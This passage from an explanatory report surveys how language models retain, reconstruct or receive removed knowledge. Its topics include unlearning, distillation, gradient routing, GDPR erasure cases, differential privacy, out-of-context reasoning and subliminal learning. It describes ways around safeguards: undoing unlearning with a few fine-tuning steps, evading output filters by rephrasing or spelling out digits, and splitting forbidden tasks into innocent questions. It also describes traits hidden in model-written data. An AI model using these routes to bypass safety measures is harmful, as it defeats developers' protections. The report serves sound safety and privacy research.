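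Embedding-Corrupted Prompts detects requests about the subject to be forgotten and garbles them before they reach the model. Łucki and colleagues note that this method outperformed the unlearning methods they knew of, but they left it out of their study because it doesn't change the weights, so it can't have removed any knowledge.

If a filter can match an unlearning method on a benchmark, the benchmark isn't measuring removal. Thaker and colleagues drew this conclusion and called for tests that could distinguish filtering from unlearning. They did not claim that filters solve the whole problem.

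The comparison favors the filter for a company that keeps its weights private. Unlearning may still be worth adding as a second barrier, and circuit breaking's results against prompts are a good argument for it. Users of an open-weight model can simply remove the filter, whereas they have to do some work to undo unlearning. But that advantage is very small when 10 harmless passages are enough to undo it.

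### Training a copy on the unlearned model's answers

Researchers have tried two ways to remove the knowledge fully. One is to transfer the wanted abilities to new weights, because unlearning leaves knowledge in the original ones.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned something unwanted and fine-tuned it to imitate a second model that had never seen the unwanted data. The second model was the best possible target for unlearning. The first model learned to behave like it, but a few steps of further training still brought the unwanted ability back. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behavior a great deal while leaving the underlying ability intact, so the choice of training objective isn't the only reason unlearning fails.

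They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of an unlearned one. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. The student acquired the teacher's behavior without its hidden abilities, presumably because knowledge that doesn't affect the teacher's outputs is, in effect, filtered out of the student's training data.

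Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues proposed a cheaper version called Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO):

1. Unlearn the knowledge with an ordinary method.
2. Copy the unlearned model and add random noise to the copy's weights, damaging everything in them.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs.

More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair, so the developer can choose between greater robustness and a faster repair. At the strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch with perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

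For the largest models, 60% of the cost of retraining is still enormous, and few developers would pay it to fix one problem. But companies already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones. If they unlearn the dangerous knowledge from the large model first, the small one may lack it too, at little extra cost.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be cut out

The other approach prepares for removal during pretraining. Normally, every training example can change every weight, which is why nobody can later find the weights that hold a particular subject. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which examples change which weights. In ordinary training, each weight w changes according to

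w ← w − η × g

where g is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that the example calls for, and η is the step size. Gradient routing adds a mask m, chosen by the developer for each combination of example and weight:

w ← w − η × m × g

If the mask value m is 0, the example has no effect on that weight. A developer can, for instance, set aside part of the network for virology and use the mask to stop virology papers from changing weights outside it. Deleting that part after training removes most of what the model learned from the papers.

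The method doesn't need perfect labels. Cloud and colleagues found that it could localize an ability even when they applied the mask to only some of the relevant data. This is probably because once the reserved weights have begun to handle virology, they also respond to unlabeled virology papers and absorb much of what the model learns from them. With filtering, by contrast, the model learns freely from any document that the filter misses.

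*Beyond Data Filtering* builds on this work with a method that handles wrong labels better than filtering does. The paper tests the method by removing one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the biology as after RMU. Fine-tuning reverses RMU so quickly, however, that seven times as many steps may still be few. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

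Gradient routing also doesn't help a developer who discovers the problem late, because the developer has to choose the subject before pretraining and label at least some of the data, as with a filter. Its main practical advantage over filtering is still that one training run produces both a model with the knowledge and one without it.

Ordinary unlearning and distillation offer this choice too, because the developer can keep the original model. Li and colleagues recommend giving the original only to users, such as virologists and security professionals, whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. The public model would then not need to be good at virology, but the provider would have to verify its customers reliably and keep the original weights from leaking.

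## Deleting a person's data or blocking its output

Suppose a chatbot recites Susan's phone number, and she asks the company to erase it. Most unlearning methods would only hide the number, so the company has to either retrain the model without it or block the chatbot from outputting it.

### Finding the records

To delete a person's data, a developer must first find it, which can be difficult. In June 2023, someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train its models. This led to a complaint to Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training text has no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but this would not find everything about the person.

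OpenAI found no instance of the address. The person also objected to the use of their data for training, and OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. This doesn't change existing models. The regulator treated the complaint as resolved because the person did not reply to its last letter.

A search for Susan's number could similarly miss a page that has the number with spaces instead of hyphens, or one that lists it as the number of "the vet on Mill Lane" without naming her.

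### What retraining achieves

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a deletion misses some copies. The researchers trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights on about 34 billion tokens of web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted these 50-token passages from the training data, trained new models from scratch and repeated the test. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

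This happened mainly because the researchers had deleted only exact matches. If another page contains the same passage with one word changed, an exact filter keeps that page, and the model can learn the passage from it. Liu and colleagues searched for near-copies of a random sample of the surviving passages and found some for every passage in the sample.

Stricter filters worked much better. The strictest removed any 50-token stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, and the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Many of those it completed were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model trained on different web pages could also complete a larger share of them, which suggests that the models were continuing a pattern rather than remembering a text. The researchers found no case of a model creatively composing a deleted passage.

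In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the effect in another family of models with a version of this experiment, one of ten they ran during a single training run. Their model completed 74.4% of the sequences they tested without having seen them word for word. This figure is a share of the tested sequences, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40%.

These results are less discouraging for Susan than they look, because Liu and colleagues tested only passages that a model already recited, and some of those that survived were famous quotations, which many websites copy. Her number follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen its seven digits has about a one in ten million chance of guessing them. Retraining should therefore work if the company finds every copy of the number. People whose details appear in many online directories are harder to protect.

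A model can also learn to reproduce a text from damaged copies alone. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for existing models to have seen, made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, and fine-tuned the models on those. In one test they replaced about half the tokens in each version with random ones, and even a model with 0.5 billion weights could then complete the original word for word. Models could generally still complete the originals when the altered versions had letters randomly switched between upper and lower case, but mostly could not when the texts were split into short chunks. Larger models tended to do better.

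The researchers built these versions on purpose, and few people's details appear online in hundreds of forms. But this is a clear example of reconstruction, because each version lacked some of the text and the model filled the gaps from the others.

### What deletion does to other people

If the company finds all of Susan's records, retraining without them guarantees that they did not shape the new model. This guarantee doesn't cover the people whose records remain, and retraining can make some of their records easier to expose.

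*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) studies membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the model never recites any training data. For example, knowing that someone's record helped train a model for an HIV clinic could reveal that they were a patient there. The attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's confidence on the record is closer to the target model's.

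The researchers attacked image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures, to identify which pictures were in the training data. When set to misidentify only one in 10,000 outside pictures as training data, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of the training pictures. Most of these were among the 5,000 most exposed pictures, and the attack identified only 0.1% of the other 45,000. Deleting those 5,000 pictures should therefore have made the attack 15 times less successful.

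When the researchers deleted some of the pictures and retrained the model, the attack still identified 0.6% of those that remained. Its success rate had fallen by a little more than half, which the paper describes as a twofold improvement, but the remaining pictures were about six times as exposed as before.

Carlini and colleagues call this an onion effect because removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another. Models tend to memorize unusual examples, and these are the easiest to detect. A fairly unusual picture is less conspicuous while the data also contains a few stranger ones like it, but it becomes an outlier once they are removed.

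There is good evidence for this explanation. Deleting 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Adding 5,000 unrelated pictures after deleting the outliers did not help either, which suggests that only similar pictures hide one another. For ten pictures that the deletion had exposed, the attacker's average accuracy rose from 71% to 90%. Deleting just 25 influential pictures for each one produced more than half of that increase.

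Deleting even a few records can matter, so someone might abuse the right to erasure. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could expose a particular person by choosing which records to have deleted. The attacker would need the right to delete those records, perhaps from having contributed them.

#### Email addresses

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model. They inserted email addresses from the published correspondence of the energy company Enron into Wikipedia articles, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on these articles. They then prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and collected the addresses it produced.

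The researchers deleted those addresses and fine-tuned the original model again. The same prompts now produced other addresses. They had to repeat this four times until no more appeared, and different prompts might still have revealed some. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Training is partly random, so a new model might recite different addresses even if nobody had deleted anything. To check, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the full data. In every trial, the models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than the full-data models did. The original model had also assigned higher probabilities to the newly exposed addresses than to those that never appeared. The newly exposed addresses had probably been close to memorized already, and the deletion was enough to make the new models recite them.

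Adding some people's data can also expose other people's. When the researchers doubled the number of addresses, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. In some cases, adding addresses made those already in the data more than seven times as easy to extract. Further training could also make the model output an address it had been trained on earlier but had not output before, often because the new text contained similar names. The researchers found 177 such cases. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, only 10 of the addresses still appeared.

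These experiments used small models, and Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on text with an unusual number of addresses. Deleting one person's records from the training text of a large commercial model would probably have a much smaller effect on most other people. Even so, a company that retrains after an erasure request should test the new model for leaks of anyone's data, not just the data of the person who asked.

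### Limiting the effect of every record

Differential privacy avoids this problem by protecting every record in advance. It limits how much the trained model can depend on any one of them. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed, and S any set of possible trained models. A training method is differentially private if

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

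When ε is small, the two probabilities are almost the same, so nobody can learn much about whether a record was in the data. The number δ allows for a very small chance that the guarantee fails.

To meet this condition, developers usually change the training procedure. They calculate how each example would change the weights, shrink any change above a set size, and add random noise to the total. The size limit keeps an unusual record from affecting the model much, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

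The guarantee also limits membership inference. If δ is small enough to ignore, an attacker can correctly identify a record at most e^ε times as often as they wrongly identify an outsider. Carlini and colleagues allowed one false identification in 10,000. At that rate, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible rate of correct identification |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011% |
| 1 | 0.027% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 30% |

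Their attack on ordinary models averaged 1.5%, so a guarantee with an ε of 5 would not rule out that result. Real attacks usually succeed less often than the guarantee allows, but a developer who advertises differential privacy without stating ε guarantees very little privacy.

The guarantee holds for any dataset, unlike the protection that one outlier gives another, so deleting Susan's records can't push someone else above the limit, provided the developer trains the new model in the same way. The main drawback is lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues cite research showing that a model may have to memorize rare examples to be accurate on some kinds of data.

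The guarantee normally covers one record at a time, so near-copies weaken it. If Susan's number appears in five documents and ε is 1 for each document, the effective ε for her number is 5. The developer could treat everything about her as a single record, but would first have to find it all, which OpenAI said it can't do.

### Traits that no record contains

A model can also reveal things about Susan that appear nowhere in its training data. If she writes online that she missed the last ferry to Bainbridge Island after helping her daughter move into a college dormitory, a reader can guess that she lives near Seattle and is probably in her forties or fifties. A language model can guess this too, and can make similar guesses about thousands of people.

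In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested whether models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of an AI system's security and privacy, cites this work as evidence that models can infer a person's age, location and occupation from indirect clues.

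Deleting Susan's posts from the training data wouldn't prevent such guesses, because anyone can paste the posts into a prompt. The model then needs only general knowledge, such as where the ferry goes and how old students usually are. This resembles the loan file without a race column, except that here the proxies are ordinary facts, which a developer can't delete without making the model much less useful. Differential privacy doesn't help either, since no single training record is responsible for the guess.

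AI agents are another place where personal data can remain. *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes research in which attackers recovered private information from an agent's memory just by sending it queries, and other work on how the skills an agent learns can retain sensitive details from earlier conversations. Retraining the underlying model would not remove data from the agent's memory or skills, so an erasure request has to cover them separately.

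### Blocking the answer

An output filter costs far less than retraining and takes effect at once. It leaves the training data unchanged, so it avoids the risk that deleting one person's data will expose someone else's. It also works when nobody knows where the model got the information.

One common kind of output filter, a recitation filter, stops a model from copying protected text. The developer indexes every run of, for example, ten words in that text. As the model writes, the filter blocks any word that would complete one of those runs, so the model has to generate a different one.

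Such a filter looks for matching words, as Liu and colleagues' deletion filter did, so it also misses near-copies. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy, but the model could still output the text with small changes. Slightly changing the prompt's style was often enough to get around the filter. The researchers also found ways around the filter in GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant.

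Paraphrase is an even bigger problem for personal data, because revealing the fact does harm however it is worded. A filter for ten-word runs would not catch a seven-digit phone number. The developer could block that exact number, but the model might spell out the digits as words or give them one at a time in separate replies. Blocking every answer that mentions Susan would be more reliable, but it would also suppress harmless information about her and other people with the same name.

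### Blocking is not correcting

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints that test how this requirement applies to ChatGPT.

The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb objects that the false information would still be in the system, and argues that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shares.

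The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The crimes were invented, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In its complaint, noyb (2025) asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also suggests a fine.

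OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, which improves its accuracy. noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but maintains that the false information may remain in the model's data because OpenAI uses conversations for training by default. It also maintains that only retraining the whole model could guarantee the information's removal.

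noyb is right that search doesn't correct the model. It supplies better in-context information and leaves the weights as they were, so the old answer could return if the search failed. The remedy that noyb requests has a similar weakness. Fine-tuning a model to give the right answer is an output constraint, and further training may undo it.

It is less clear that retraining would solve the problem. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks point out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that models invent such statements rather than copy them from errors in the training data. If so, there may be no false record to delete. A model retrained without any mention of Holmen could still invent a story about him, and might be more likely to, since it would have less information about him.

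The story was also hard to reproduce. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that the news site could not get the claims from ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb said that other accounts had received the same answer, but it had not shared evidence of this. A regulator that ordered OpenAI to remove the story would find it difficult to check whether the company had done so, because the model was already giving harmless replies to other people.

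OpenAI does not promise that either strategy will work. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* quotes the form's warning that a request "does not guarantee" removal from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, says the company will consider requests to correct or remove false information based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". It also advises people not to rely on the accuracy of the models' output.

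Neither complaint has led to a reported decision. According to noyb's page for the first case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. Ireland's regulator passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending late that year. Ireland has also led the Holmen case since June 2025. In about November 2026, 20 months after filing the Holmen complaint, noyb still listed it as pending.

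### When the model itself contains personal data

Susan's right to erasure applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, declined to give one answer for all models. Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must meet two conditions:

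- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

In both cases, the regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An output filter can help with the second condition, but not with the first if outsiders can get the weights. Differential privacy can help with both.

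If a model meets the test, the GDPR does not apply to its weights, although it can still apply to personal data the company processes when people use the model. If the model fails, Susan has a much stronger argument that the company must erase her data from the weights, not just keep it out of the answers.

A company can support its case by attacking its own model, but the results may not last. Carlini and colleagues warn that a membership inference test applies only to the exact dataset the model was trained on. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, addresses that seemed safe could be extracted after further training. A model that passes the test could therefore fail it after its next update, even if the new data are unrelated to Susan.

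The Opinion also addresses models that a developer unlawfully trained on personal data. Regulators can order the developer to erase that data, or to erase the model itself if erasing the data would not be enough and the measure is proportionate.

A model may invent a statement about a real person without drawing on any personal data. Jansen and Meyerdierks argue that whether such a statement is itself personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the story about Holmen as fact, using his full name and real details of his life, so on this view the story would probably count as personal data. The GDPR's accuracy rule would then apply to the answer even if the weights contained nothing about him.

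## Facts a language model infers or is given after they were left out

A language model can still gain knowledge that its developer kept out of training. It may infer the missing facts from the text that remains, in which case they are in the weights before release, perhaps without the developer noticing. Someone using the model may also supply the facts through a prompt or a search tool, so that the model only has to understand them.

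### The unnamed city

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes nontrivial reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't appear in the text it is processing. The reasoning might happen inside the network as the model answers, or gradually during training. In the inductive kind, a model trains on many separate facts and infers an underlying fact that no document states.

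Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with code names. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. The points at that distance from Sydney form a circle. The distance to another city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance is normally enough to choose between them. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each of five places. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the place being described, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorized figures.

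Ten fine-tuned models were asked to name the cities behind labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris, and they answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also often pick out the country and a typical food, though the fine-tuning examples mentioned neither. They did this without writing out any reasoning.

In this experiment, the city represents a dangerous fact that a developer has removed, and the distances represent hints in ordinary documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory methods. Knowing that the city is Paris makes the distances easier to predict, so training favors a model that infers the city. Training on loan files with no race column favors a model that infers race for the same reason.

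The researchers tried five tasks:

| Task | What the model trained on | What it had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city a code name stands for | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities from 22 of 24 models showed whether their coin favored heads by 70% or 80% |
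| Functions | Pairs of inputs and outputs | The rule linking them | Could write code for most of the simple rules |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine, because telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

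Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model did worse on every task and essentially failed at locations, coins and parity. The comparison is uneven, since fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, but going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt hardly helped. A developer therefore can't rule out hints in a set of documents by pasting some into a prompt and asking for the missing fact. Newer models might do better on that check, as GPT-4 did in preliminary runs. Letting them write out their reasoning, which the researchers didn't allow, might also help.

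The inferences were unreliable. GPT-3.5 struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition, and was only 6% better than the baseline at applying one inferred function to the output of another. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave it. On three of them it was no better at the training task, so its advantage came from inferring more from what it had learned. The researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time could make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Both models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

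### What newer models can infer

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the location and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model almost never made the inference when they added weights to every layer, but when they added weights to only one layer, it did well on a function task and had some success with locations. Training settings, as well as the training text, can therefore affect whether a model infers a fact.

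The added weights shifted the model's internal activity by nearly the same amount in the same direction each time, which researchers call adding a steering vector. Wang and colleagues suggest that this pushes the model toward a concept it already has. Gemma already has a great deal of information about Tokyo from pretraining, so it only has to connect a code name to that information.

If that explanation is right, models probably have a limited ability to reconstruct what was filtered out. A model that has read almost nothing about a field has no existing concept to connect the hints to, so it would have to build one. GPT-3.5 did learn functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, but it could build those from arithmetic it already knew.

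A model may also make false inferences. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that in five language models, the same tendency to associate concepts produces correct inferences when the concepts are causally related and hallucinations when they aren't. Someone who asked a filtered model for a missing laboratory step could get a correct answer or a hallucination, and a novice might not be able to tell which.

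#### Joining separate facts

A model may also need to combine facts from different documents to infer dangerous knowledge. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional facts, then asked questions that required two of them. The models could answer when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, they could combine facts that had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but failed when the facts came from separate documents.

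Newer models can do more of this inference without writing out their reasoning, at least with facts they know from pretraining. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

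These tests forbid written reasoning, but a user can allow it. A model that can recall two harmless facts can then write both down and work out what follows. In that case, the more important limit is whether the filter left in enough facts to derive the missing one.

#### Recognizing a chatbot from its behavior

Abduction is inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models could do this using facts from training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on text that described the behavior of three fictitious chatbots but contained no examples of it. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

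The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name. GPT-4o often identified itself as Pangolin when the replies were in German. It did poorly with the other two chatbots, and Axolotl's replies made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini did poorly with all three. Models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot.

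In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages, each using replies with more words that began with vowels. A model already trained on descriptions of this behavior learned it more strongly than one that wasn't. Filtering out every example of a behavior but keeping descriptions of it may therefore leave a model that learns the behavior faster in later training.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

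In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger way for a model to acquire something that a filter had removed, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
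3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on what is left.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student model chooses cats more often after training, although it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues also passed on traits through code and mathematical reasoning, and later experiments did so through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that favored a particular animal paraphrased unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The student picked up the preference even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

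In the Paris experiment, a person with an atlas could work out from the distances that City 50337 is Paris, and so could any sufficiently capable model. The teacher's preference for cats, by contrast, can't be worked out by thinking about what the numbers mean. It slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student built like the teacher responds to those changes.

#### Why a shared starting point matters

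Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights, and offered a mathematical reason. A simplified version assumes that teacher and student both start from weights w, and that training has moved the teacher to w + d. If the change is small, it shifts the teacher's outputs by Jd, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. A student that trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's takes a first step of

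s = η × JᵀJd

where η is the step size. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

d · s = η × ‖Jd‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers. The guarantee doesn't apply to a student that starts from different weights, because its J is different.

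*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a teacher model to love an animal acts much like adding a steering vector, and that the student model learns a similar vector. Reversing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the acquired behavior. Steering vectors from one model were much less useful for predicting another model's numbers, because the two models represent the same concept differently.

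Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared base model. They trained many students on number lists and counted those that preferred the target animal more than any comparison student did. In November 2026, after that result, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) still described a shared base model as a condition.

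| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

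A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger in this setting. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities included the ones for animal names. When the researchers left these out while training a student of a different size with a related method, almost nothing passed on. Some of the transfer between different models is therefore probably ordinary learning from meaning.

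Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, but Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning of a small model. The effect can also depend on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

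Developers can't rule out an unwanted trait by inspecting the content of model-written training data. Checking which model wrote the data is more useful, because the risk is greatest when that model and the student share a base model. This may partly explain why Lee, Foote and colleagues' students, which started from random weights, didn't inherit the hidden abilities of the unlearned models that taught them. However, the experiments on number lists mostly concern simple preferences, and none passed on a body of scientific knowledge.

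### When the user supplies the knowledge

Even perfect deletion can't stop a model from using what someone tells it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. They divide knowledge into basic facts (axioms) and the facts that follow from them (theorems). In their example, something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

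Suppose a developer removes "tiger" from a model by exact unlearning. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. A user can define a "florp" as a big, striped cat and then ask about florps. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete those concepts too, and the model could no longer reason about zebras. Similarly, a model trained without the word "bomb" might infer how to make a bomb if it has learned enough chemistry and a user describes the properties of the substance they want.

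In symbols, let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and X the forbidden questions. The claim is that for some prompt,

M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the forbidden data, so a better method wouldn't stop the model from inferring the missing facts or being given them later. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter requests and replies. They limit this argument to dangerous or otherwise forbidden content. It doesn't apply if Susan wants her phone number removed from a company's model, because it doesn't matter that she could type it back in.

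They also expect filters to be imperfect, because the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on context, and a user can split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions. For open-weight models, whose users can remove a filter, Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that both blocks the use of supplied information and survives tampering.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did make good use of papers containing dangerous knowledge when the prompt included them. The problem is more serious when the user has to supply less information. A user can define a tiger in one sentence, but a working knowledge of virology might take thousands of pages, and some of it may not be written down anywhere.

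#### Does it help only people who already have the information?

One reply is that the model gives little to someone who pastes a dangerous paper into a prompt, because they have already found it. This is a good answer if the danger lies in a single fact, such as the name of an ingredient. It is weaker if the paper is hard to understand, because a novice may be able to download the paper but not use it, and the model can explain it, adapt it and help when something goes wrong.

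The reply also doesn't cover the bomb example, where the user supplies only a description and the model derives the rest, and it doesn't fully cover models that can search for the missing information themselves. To measure how much a filter hampers such searches, Casper and colleagues propose giving search tools to models with and without knowledge of a field and comparing them on complex, realistic tasks.

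### The missing test

Nobody has shown that a language model can reconstruct a real dangerous capability from filtered text. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how much harmless data it would take and how that depends on model size. The Paris experiment is weak evidence that it would happen in practice, because every training example was a hint about one of five cities, whereas in pretraining a few hints might be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences.

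The low scores of existing filtered models suggest that reconstruction is limited at their size, but they don't measure it directly. If a filtered model answers some questions correctly, it might have inferred the answers, or the filter might have missed some documents. A test could separate these explanations as follows:

1. Choose a harmless technical field, such as dye-making, and have experts write two sets of questions. Answers in the first set follow from general chemistry. Those in the second, such as the trade name of a dye, can't be derived from anything else.
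2. Train one model on all the text, another without the text on dyes, and a third without either that text or the general facts from which the first set of answers follow. Replace whatever is removed with unrelated text, so that all three train on the same amount.
3. Test the models without search tools, both with and without written reasoning.
4. Repeat this at several sizes.

If the filter missed documents, the second model should do better than chance on both sets. If the model is reconstructing knowledge, it should do better than the third model mainly on the derivable answers. Suppose the three models score 80%, 45% and 30% on those. The reconstructed share is then

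(45 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 30%

The third model might score badly because it no longer understands the questions. To check, the researchers could give it passages containing the answers. If it still failed, the comparison would overstate how well a model can reconstruct the omitted facts.

This would be affordable for models of modest size. By a common rule of thumb, training a model like the ones O'Brien and colleagues built takes about 16,000 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost roughly $60,000 at $4 an hour. Their filtered and unfiltered models could serve as two of the three models needed for biology, if experts sorted the questions in the same way.

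A cheaper first step would be to plant hints about many made-up places in ordinary pretraining text, ten for some places and ten thousand for others. Researchers could then ask the trained model to identify each place and see how many hints it needs. If larger models needed far fewer hints, a filter that worked on a small model could fail on a large one trained on the same text.

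## Refusal training and safety classifiers

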